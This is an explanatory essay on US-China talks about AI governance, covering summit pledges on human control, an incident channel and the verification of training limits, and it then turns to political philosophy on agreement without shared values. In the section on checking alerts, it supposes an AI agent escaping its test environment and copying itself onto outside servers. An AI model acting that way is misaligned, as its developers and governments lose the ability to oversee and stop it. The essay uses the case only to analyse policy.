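Afterwards the United States called the talks "candid and constructive", and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Each government also reported a complaint. The American complaint concerned the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs takes this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. If so, the two sides came closer to arguing about values in Geneva than they did in any later statement. The talks produced no joint text, project or rule.

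Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it.

A statement of this kind is easy to make because it requires neither government to give anything up. It also leaves much unresolved. A president with only minutes to decide, and no evidence of incoming missiles except an AI system's warning, would still formally control the decision.

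### How the talks resumed

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks and focused on chips. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. By July the group had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei had turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. China therefore could not examine a tool that might break into its systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a different worry, that such models might reach "non-state actors", which would include criminals and terrorists.

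Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time, and Trump sounded undecided when he told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other".

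The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This put officials who mainly handle tariffs in charge of the AI talks. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had instead recommended regular contact between technical specialists, with export controls discussed in a separate forum.

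Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results within about a day of each other. Both texts set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also records the Chinese agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts together.

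The American and Chinese texts differ in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The White House used "super intelligence", or "SI", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean AI that surpasses humans. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text used "AI" throughout.

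The governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Nobody explained what would count as an AI incident. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

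Both sides described what they wanted from the November round. Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper Sing Tao reported that in September he had also named agents that escape control as a main subject.

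The Chinese list was more demanding, at least as described in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two countries would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that there had not been enough time in September for such details. The commentary is not an official proposal, so it is weak evidence that China would accept penalties for failing to report incidents.

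### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not say that Trump agreed. According to Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship, but neither report says whether it will cover AI.

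Bessent gave a stronger account on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

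These versions would allow different uses of AI. If a general ordered an attack and drones then picked their own targets, that would break a rule about "any military decisions" but comply with one about launching major operations. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The Chinese reports may leave the pledge out because Xi did not agree to it in those words, or because officials thought his sentence on human control covered it. Summaries of such meetings are always selective. But both governments had published matching terms for the incident channel in September, so there is much less evidence for the Shenzhen pledge than for the channel.

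Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account, since a president can promise to keep soldiers in charge of his own weapons without accepting any rule for American companies. The pledge is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare. But the Pentagon objected to a vendor setting such a limit, so it could consistently adopt a similar one itself, though it has not published one that matches Bessent's words.

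It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither of Xinhua's two reports on the Shenzhen meeting mentions a session, nor do Bessent's reported remarks afterwards. A Brookings online event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), still treated the next steps as an open question.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) also says the meeting is expected. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce as topics for Miami, but not AI.

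### What has been agreed

| Occasion | Wording or result | Who confirmed it | Values mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreed text | Each government issued its own summary | None agreed; the United States complained of "misuse" |
| Lima, November 2024 | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House, on behalf of both leaders | Human control |
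| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold a dialogue between the two governments | China's Foreign Ministry; Trump and Bessent in interviews | China mentioned "human civilization" and "common welfare" |
| Washington, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a channel for incidents | Both governments | None in the AI terms |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involve humans in "any" or "major" military decisions | Bessent | Human control |

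None of these is a treaty, and either president could abandon any of them without breaking international law. Agreeing to "exchange views" commits a government to little more than attending the talks.

Human control is the only principle that recurs in the agreed wording, which never mentions democracy, human rights or socialism. The principle does not specify which humans should have control. A chatbot is under human control whether it follows every instruction from the Communist Party or every instruction from its user.

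Xi wants the relationship as a whole to rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". These values concern how governments treat each other and have no bearing on how a chatbot treats its users. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning similarly said on 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains, that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive groups, China News Service reported. Bessent told an American audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. China wants the United Nations to remain the main channel and regards the talks as an addition to it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

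### What the talks should try to achieve

American specialists disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to safety agreements that would probably restrict Chinese AI development to some degree and American development slightly. Limits on development would address the danger most directly, because they could stop developers from building models that might escape or help terrorists. But McGuire also wants the United States to tighten export controls and keep the largest possible lead. A Chinese negotiator who read both proposals could reasonably conclude that the safety limits, like the export controls, were meant to preserve that lead.

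Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes using the talks to manage crises. The two governments would define red lines for cyber operations, biological threats, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use of AI by other groups. Red lines are useful in an emergency only if both sides already understand them the same way. Agreeing on cyber operations would be especially hard because each government would have to set limits on things its own spies might do.

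Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment prefers what he calls parallel action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons and tells the other about them. The Lima statement worked this way. Under parallel action, neither country has to make a concession, and one country's failure to follow through does not excuse the other from doing so.

MacCarthy and Schonander, who report all three positions, build on Sheehan's and make the most modest proposal. They want technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They don't think the talks should aim for a treaty "or even shared norms", though red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

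In the American test, for example, GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks on software. The testers could explain their method to their Chinese counterparts, who could repeat the test and decide for themselves what to do. The testers would have to leave out some details, because people could learn how to break into a power station from a good test of whether a model can do it.

The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether a country would want a safety measure even if its rival did nothing. Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons is such a measure, since a false alarm that started a war would be a disaster for the country that launched first. So is testing whether a model helps amateurs make a virus. For measures like these, parallel action and technical exchange are enough. But a country that adopted a limit on training by itself would fall behind, so such a limit requires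 a bargain with some way to catch cheating.

MacCarthy and Schonander's modest agenda for the talks also leaves out the measure most relevant to Bessent's stated aim in May, which was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but MacCarthy and Schonander would not use the talks to press China to restrict such models, because China would see this as an attempt to hold it back, and because American policy encourages open models too.

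The governments have so far done a little more than MacCarthy and Schonander advised. The incident channel fits their plan, which allows for urgent contact between meetings. If Bessent is right about Shenzhen, the presidents have also stated a shared norm, though both countries can claim to follow it already. McGuire's constraints look unlikely. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

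### Checking an incident alert

A government that receives an alert can confirm part of it. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company escaped its test environment and copied itself onto rented servers in Singapore. The alert could identify the servers, and American investigators could ask to examine them.

It can be hard for governments to notice that another country has failed to warn them of an AI incident. Two days after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation, before the Soviet government had admitted anything. Foreign governments would have no such sign if an AI agent broke its developer's rules but never left the company's network. They would have to rely on spies, leaks or the developer telling its own government, which can't warn others until it learns of the incident.

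The definition of an incident matters just as much. If the channel used California's definition, which counts a loss of control only when someone is hurt, the American government could keep its promise and still not report a model that hacked a company.

If China warned that an agent attacking American power companies had escaped from a private laboratory, the warning might stop the United States from blaming the Chinese army. Bessent wants the dialogue to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. But the same warning would also be a good cover story for a real attack, so officials who distrust China might doubt it. They would have more reason to believe it if it arrived before the damage and helped them stop the agent.

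A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. If either side closes a channel when relations are bad, it will be unavailable when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

Export controls give Chinese developers another reason not to report an escaped agent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A developer reporting that an agent had escaped from one of those data centres would have to reveal that it had been using the data centre, and might lose access as a result.

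### Checking that humans are involved

Outsiders can verify very little about a promise to keep humans in military decisions. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or choose its own target, depending on its software. Satellites can't detect the difference, and an army could change the setting minutes after an inspector left.

Even with full access, an inspector would have to decide what counts as human involvement. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, which may be too little time to do more than trust the machine. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets commanders and officials decide what is appropriate.

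Each country can gather some indirect evidence by studying the other's published doctrine, military exercises and purchases, and investigators may recover logs from captured equipment after a battle. Compliance would be easier to judge if the rule covered only the launch of major operations rather than every decision, because such operations are rare, involve many people and leave more records.

Chip controls have little effect on this promise, since software that steers a drone can run on modest hardware. Distrust has a large effect, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, especially if the enemy jams its radio links. Each side therefore has a reason to prepare a fully autonomous mode and to suspect that the other has done so. Bessent argued that the pledge has "nothing to do with competition". His argument is stronger for the decision to start an operation,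 where a few minutes' delay usually does less harm than in the middle of a fight.

### Checking a limit on training

A limit on training is the easiest of the three promises to check, at least for very large runs, because the chips use so much electricity. At the speed calculated for DeepSeek-V3, about 330 trillion operations per chip per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (3.3 × 10^14) ≈ 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 84 million chip-hours.

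A developer would need about 35,000 chips to finish in 100 days. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws about 49 megawatts, as much as 40,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a building of that size and its power lines, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, so inspectors would still need to see the computers' records.

Smaller training runs are easy to hide. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, which on the same schedule would require about 1,200 chips and 1.6 megawatts. Thousands of ordinary data centres use that much power. A developer could also split a large run between several sites, although moving data between them would slow it down. As the computation needed to train a capable model falls, a useful limit would have to cover more of these small sites.

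Export controls help American officials count China's advanced chips, because they know roughly how many American companies have legally sold to China. These sales records are becoming less useful because they do not cover chips made in China. Bessent said that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy because it is building up its own supply. China has no equivalent records for the United States, but American companies announce many of their largest data centres to investors.

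Chips could report their location or how much computation they have done, but China would be unlikely to trust such a feature in American hardware. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. Inspectors from both countries could examine the designs together, but each government would have to show its rival how its best chips work.

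## Arguments about agreement without shared values

The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons shows that rivals can endorse the same rule while disagreeing about almost everything else, but not how long they will keep to it. Political philosophers and legal scholars have studied this problem mostly within single countries, where people of different religions and moral views have to live under the same laws. Since 2020, several writers have applied this work to AI.

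### Agreement from conviction and agreement from interest

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) described how opponents can accept the same rules, each for their own moral reasons. His example has three groups that all support the basic freedoms of a democracy. One believes that faith must be free, another holds a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and the third thinks these freedoms usually outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The groups don't need to convert one another, because their different beliefs lead to the same rules.

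A modus vivendi rests on the parties' interests. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Sensible negotiators choose terms that neither state would gain by breaking, given the damage to its reputation. But each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and will do so if conditions change.

To tell an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, Rawls asked what would happen if one side became much stronger. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, toleration would have ended as soon as either side became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, the stronger side would still keep the rules, because its reasons for keeping them do not depend on the balance of power.

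The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences looks like a modus vivendi. The United States withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was much weaker, but the treaty had lasted thirty years. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, challenges Rawls's view that self-interested reasoning cannot motivate restraint or cooperation. If Basu is right, agreements based on interest may last longer than Rawls expected.

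Rawls also thought a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus. Most people have never worked out exactly how their deepest beliefs relate to their country's constitution. They may accept toleration reluctantly, to end a civil war, and then see over generations that it works and that others keep to it. If they later notice a conflict with their beliefs, they may adjust the beliefs. This takes visible good faith on all sides, which is hard to show when nobody can check a promise about military software. Rawls called agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to judge the evidence that someone is following them.

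Rawls did not design his theory for relations between rival governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that the theory assumes "reasonable citizens", who don't want to force their worldview on others and who share a political culture of constitutional texts and court decisions. China and the United States have no common constitution or courts.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

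Judges who disagree about justice can still agree on who should win a case. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed that they settle on a result and a narrow reason for it, without going into fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstract question, they move to a more specific one. Sunstein thinks this contributes to social stability and lets people show one another respect.

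People can also agree on an abstract phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), counts agreements on phrases such as "freedom of speech" as incompletely theorized. These agreements help people with different views to write a constitution together. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes an example from his work, in which people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

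An agreement on an abstract phrase is likely to fail when someone has to apply it. Agreement on a particular case can last as long as similar cases keep coming up, but gives little guidance on a new kind of case because the parties never settled why they agreed.

### Two applications to AI

Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that choosing values for AI is a political problem. Even if someone found the true moral theory, they could not persuade everyone else of it, so building AI around it would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel instead looks for principles that people with different beliefs can all regard as fair. He doubts that each country's own principles will be enough, because some governments' practices are oppressive, decent people with different moral views still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide by country as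 the internet.

His main candidate for a global overlapping consensus is human rights, which people have justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But rights against violence, which have the widest support, leave most decisions about AI open. Rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance on what to aim for, but fewer people accept them.

Gabriel warns that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles found five recurring themes, including transparency and fairness, but also substantial disagreement about what those themes meant. It found too few texts from Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia. A real consensus would have to include those regions, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they had seen it in practice.

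Gabriel also proposes a method that doesn't depend on existing agreement. Rawls had asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and he suggests more tentatively that they would want it to remain under human control. The method can help to show that a rule is fair, but governments may still reject the rule because they know who they are and what they would lose.

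In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that misunderstandings cause more of the mistrust between China and the West than people suppose. For example, Western commentators often assume that China cares little about data privacy, yet in November 2019 its Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet privacy standards. They also draw on Rawls and Sunstein to argue that countries can agree on practical rules even where real differences remain. One of their examples, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is weak evidence for agreement between rivals, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

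The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong fears that norms with many different justifications become too "thin" to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that support from several traditions makes a norm more robust. Their reply is convincing when the traditions support the same conduct, as many do in condemning torture. It is much less convincing for "fairness" if the word means equal treatment in one tradition and equal results in another.

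### Two rules put to the test

A rule that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons is likely to work as a modus vivendi, because each government has a reason to keep it even if the other breaks it. But leaders may fear that an attack would leave them no chance to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed its leaders, although officers in a bunker reportedly still had to take the final step. A government that expected faster and more accurate attacks might be tempted to automate that step too.

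The American and Chinese statement also fits Sunstein's account of agreement on a particular case, because neither government had to accept the other's reasons. The statement is weaker in cases it does not mention, such as when a president orders a launch because of an AI system's warning. If the rule is meant to prevent accidents, it ought to cover the warning system, but it need not if it is meant to make a person responsible for the killing. The governments can't settle the question by appealing to a shared reason, because they never agreed on one.

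It is harder to tell whether the nuclear rule rests on an overlapping consensus. Many moral traditions hold that a person must answer for killing, and Chinese Communist doctrine holds that the Party must command the armed forces, so both could support the rule. But Rawls's test is whether a state would keep the rule even when breaking it offered a decisive advantage, and nobody knows whether either government would.

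States have no comparable self-interest in a ban on governments scoring citizens by their behaviour. The Chinese government loses little if the United States scores Americans, and the United States can't retaliate against Chinese scoring by scoring its own people. Without some outside reward, such as access to a market, the two governments have nothing to trade, so a modus vivendi is unlikely to form.

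UNESCO's members accepted a ban on social scoring, but they agreed only on an abstract phrase. Their agreement ends when someone asks whether the ban covers a blacklist of people who disobey court orders. American practices raise the same problem. *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance* (Diya, 2024) notes that American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether more than a million defendants would reoffend. COMPAS bases its scores partly on past conduct, so a strict reading of the ban might cover it.

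An overlapping consensus would require the main moral traditions to oppose scoring, at least in the same cases. The Chinese government's 2014 social credit plan presented the system as a way to encourage honesty. A government that thinks it has a duty to improve its citizens' morals resembles the sixteenth-century rulers in Rawls's example, who thought they had a duty to enforce the true religion. Ordinary people may be closer to agreement. In a survey that Diya cites, nearly 80% of Chinese respondents opposed automatic facial recognition in Beijing's commercial zones. But governments negotiate the rules, and the Chinese public can't vote its government out.

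### Whether different rules can do the same job

Countries might not need identical rules. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a report from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, calls rules "functionally equivalent" if they achieve similar outcomes by different means. The researchers studied 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and the G20. They used a language model to help sort passages by theme and checked the quotations themselves.

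All four organisations gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, but they often proposed different tools. To reduce bias, APEC recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out a system under supervision. ASEAN wants those who deploy AI to have safeguards against discrimination, and the G20 wants training data from many languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues conclude that the different tools lead to the same safety outcome.

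Policy documents can't establish whether two rules are equivalent, because they record what organisations intended and not how much bias remained afterwards. To find out, governments would have to agree on what the rules are for, how to measure success and what result is good enough. The table gives an invented example of two laws on lending software. Both governments want the gap in wrongful rejections between ethnic groups to stay below three percentage points, and they want at least half of justified complaints to lead to a corrected decision.

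| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Independent audit before use | Supervised trial before use |
| Gap in wrongful rejections | 2 points | 2 points |
| Justified complaints that lead to a correction | 70% | 5% |

The laws seem to limit bias equally well, but Country B's law fails the people whom the software wrongly rejects. Inspectors would also need to know how large the gap was before each law took effect, since a small gap could have other causes. They would have to repeat the measurements as the software changed.

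Turobov and colleagues propose that both governments show what their rules achieve and compare data protection, individual rights, oversight and remedies. They contrast this with the European Union's practice of asking whether another country's privacy law is close enough to its own. By their count, the EU practice has produced only 16 approvals, covering 25 countries, in seven years.

Functional equivalence is much less useful when the rules have different aims. The African Union wants states to control the data that passes through their networks, while APEC wants data to move freely across borders. Turobov and colleagues call these policies equivalent because each solves a problem that the organization's members face. By that reasoning, Chinese censorship and American protection of free speech would also be equivalent. The concept can help countries that share an aim but disagree about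 the means, so it doesn't apply to most disputes about political speech.

Critics also fear that companies will choose the country with the weakest rules. Turobov and colleagues reply that the regional organisations are competing to train workers and attract good investment, but they rely mostly on what those organisations say about themselves.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

Some advocates of a democratic coalition run companies that would benefit from it. In July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the Washington Post for an American-led coalition that would invest in security and data centres and help spread democratic AI. He also wanted the coalition to keep talking to China.

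Dario Amodei proposed a more confrontational version that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, limit their rivals' access and use AI to gain military superiority. They would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for support, until their rivals found it better to join than to keep competing. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again argued for keeping advanced chips from China, but added that democracies must limit their own use of AI for surveillance and propaganda. MacCarthy and Schonander mention that a US-led coalition to shape AI rules also came up at the 2026 G7 meeting.

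The strategy assumes that powerful AI will bring a large military advantage and that authoritarian governments are likely to abuse it. China's surveillance in Xinjiang is strong evidence of the risk of abuse. The strategy also assumes that democracies can keep a lead and agree on what to do with it.

A lead could allow more caution. In May, the American government estimated its lead over DeepSeek at eight months. If thorough safety tests took three months, a country with that lead could run them and still be five months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would fall behind if it ran them, so it would be tempted to skip them.

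World trade offers a partial precedent. Only 23 countries signed the 1947 agreement on tariffs that preceded the World Trade Organization. China joined the organisation in 2001, after fifteen years of negotiations in which it accepted many of the existing members' terms. But membership did not make China's government more liberal, as many Western supporters had hoped it would.

It is doubtful that democracies can keep a long lead. Capable models now need less computing power, so chip controls may not delay authoritarian states as long. Democracies also disagree about the terms they would set. The European Union has written binding AI rules, while the Trump administration rejects global governance.

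Allies have reason to question what they would gain from an American-led coalition. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to its models Fable and Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 limited to approved American users. A supporter could answer that a formal coalition would give allies the secure access they now lack, provided the United States made a binding commitment.

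### The case for including China

Supporters of including authoritarian states start from the dangers that cross borders. If China takes no part in a rule against models that help people make viruses, a Chinese model could still help someone cause a global pandemic. Supporters also argue that governments are more likely to keep rules they helped write, and that exclusion increases the pressure to race.

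ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues warn that competition between states may lead to too little investment in safe AI. Several researchers told them about workshops on Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, an official body that shares methods for testing advanced models, also excluded China when it started in November 2024. Chinese officials have less reason to trust test results if they had no part in designing the tests.

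The Cold War provides the best historical evidence. A community of arms control experts helped create a shared understanding of the nuclear danger, which made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists exchanged views even when their governments barely trusted each other. But both governments could count missiles from satellites, which is much easier than checking what an AI model can do.

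There is less direct evidence that excluding China makes AI less safe. Rivalry does affect policy, as Trump's reluctance to add guardrails shows. Including China in talks would not necessarily end that rivalry, and American companies would still compete with one another.

Supporters of a coalition reply that rules broad enough for China to accept will be too vague to matter, or impossible to verify. The UN resolutions on AI support the first objection, and the pledge to involve humans in military decisions supports the second. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but even he thinks a joint limit on AI help with biological weapons might be possible, because dictatorships also fear bioterrorism. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire likewise thinks tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

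The choice between the two strategies depends partly on the rule. Democracies can protect their own citizens' privacy without China, but they need its cooperation to stop a pandemic. A limit on AI training would also need China's cooperation, since a coalition that stopped training on its own could lose its lead.

### Whether common standards make repression look legitimate

A standard that China accepts could still do harm if it made repression look respectable. Diya describes how this can happen through the wording of international texts. Over the past decade, Chinese and Russian diplomats have proposed UN resolutions that use the term "information security" more broadly than democracies do. Democracies usually take the term to mean protecting computers and data, but the broader meaning can include control over what people read and write. A government that endorses the phrase may therefore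 unintentionally support censorship.

Authoritarian governments can also copy a democracy's law without the courts that restrain its use. In 2017 Germany passed a law that required social media companies to remove illegal content quickly and appoint a local representative. Diya cites a study by the think tank Justitia that found the law had served as a template for censorship in 13 countries. Some governments have used similar requirements to threaten companies' local staff with prosecution.

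The European ban on manipulative AI could be abused in the same way. In 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Indian prime minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The Indian government then issued a non-binding advisory telling companies to seek permission before releasing "unreliable" models. Diya argues that if India adopted the European ban without strong independent institutions, the government could use it to prohibit Gemini.

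The 1975 Helsinki Accords are a good counterexample. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in return it accepted a section on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow then formed a group to monitor whether the government kept its promises. The authorities imprisoned many of its members, but the text gave them and foreign governments specific commitments to cite. A common AI standard could help critics in the same way if it were precise and governments published enough information for critics to use it. Diya also wants to keep international rules, but with more transparent procedures, a role for groups outside government, and room for local differences within human rights law.

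The objection has little force against the nuclear rule, which gives a government no new excuse for how it treats its citizens. It is stronger against a vague ban on social scoring, because a government that constantly watches a minority could truthfully report that it gives nobody a score.

### What the division into two camps hides

Both strategies sort countries into democracies and authoritarian states, a division that hides abuses in democracies. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS, for example, wrongly rated black defendants as being at higher risk of reoffending about twice as often as it did white defendants. Diya also cites a 2019 count in which 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance and 32 used surveillance technology from American companies.

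Some countries are hard to classify as democratic or authoritarian. Diya calls India and Brazil two of the world's most populous democracies, and later lists both among "authoritarian and hybrid regimes". A coalition of democracies would have to decide whether to admit them, and both might refuse to choose a side.

ASEAN, whose members include democratic Indonesia and one-party Vietnam, avoids that choice. Turobov and colleagues report that it has agreed to work with the United States on compatible AI rules and with India on skills and infrastructure, and has formally "noted" China's governance initiative without endorsing it. The disagreement over whether data should cross borders freely also does not follow the divide between democratic and authoritarian states.

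For many poorer countries, American, European and Chinese rules are all foreign. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) warn in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that exporting any of these rules can repeat the colonial habit of imposing one society's ideas on another. People may also suffer harms that the imported rules have no terms to describe. For example, a law that regulates AI through employers would not protect a street vendor whose payment app unfairly denies her credit. In Southeast Asia, about 117 million people depend on very small businesses, many of them informal.

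Gwagwa and Mollema propose a narrower consensus on the main benefits and harms of AI, with agreed procedures for coordination and essential standards. They want people from the global South to help decide what counts as a harm. Bringing China into talks with the United States would not achieve this, because neither government represents Kenya or Bolivia.

The labels "democratic" and "authoritarian" still capture an important difference in what people can do about abuses. A court ruled against police in South Wales when they used facial recognition unlawfully, whereas a Uyghur in Xinjiang has no independent court to turn to.
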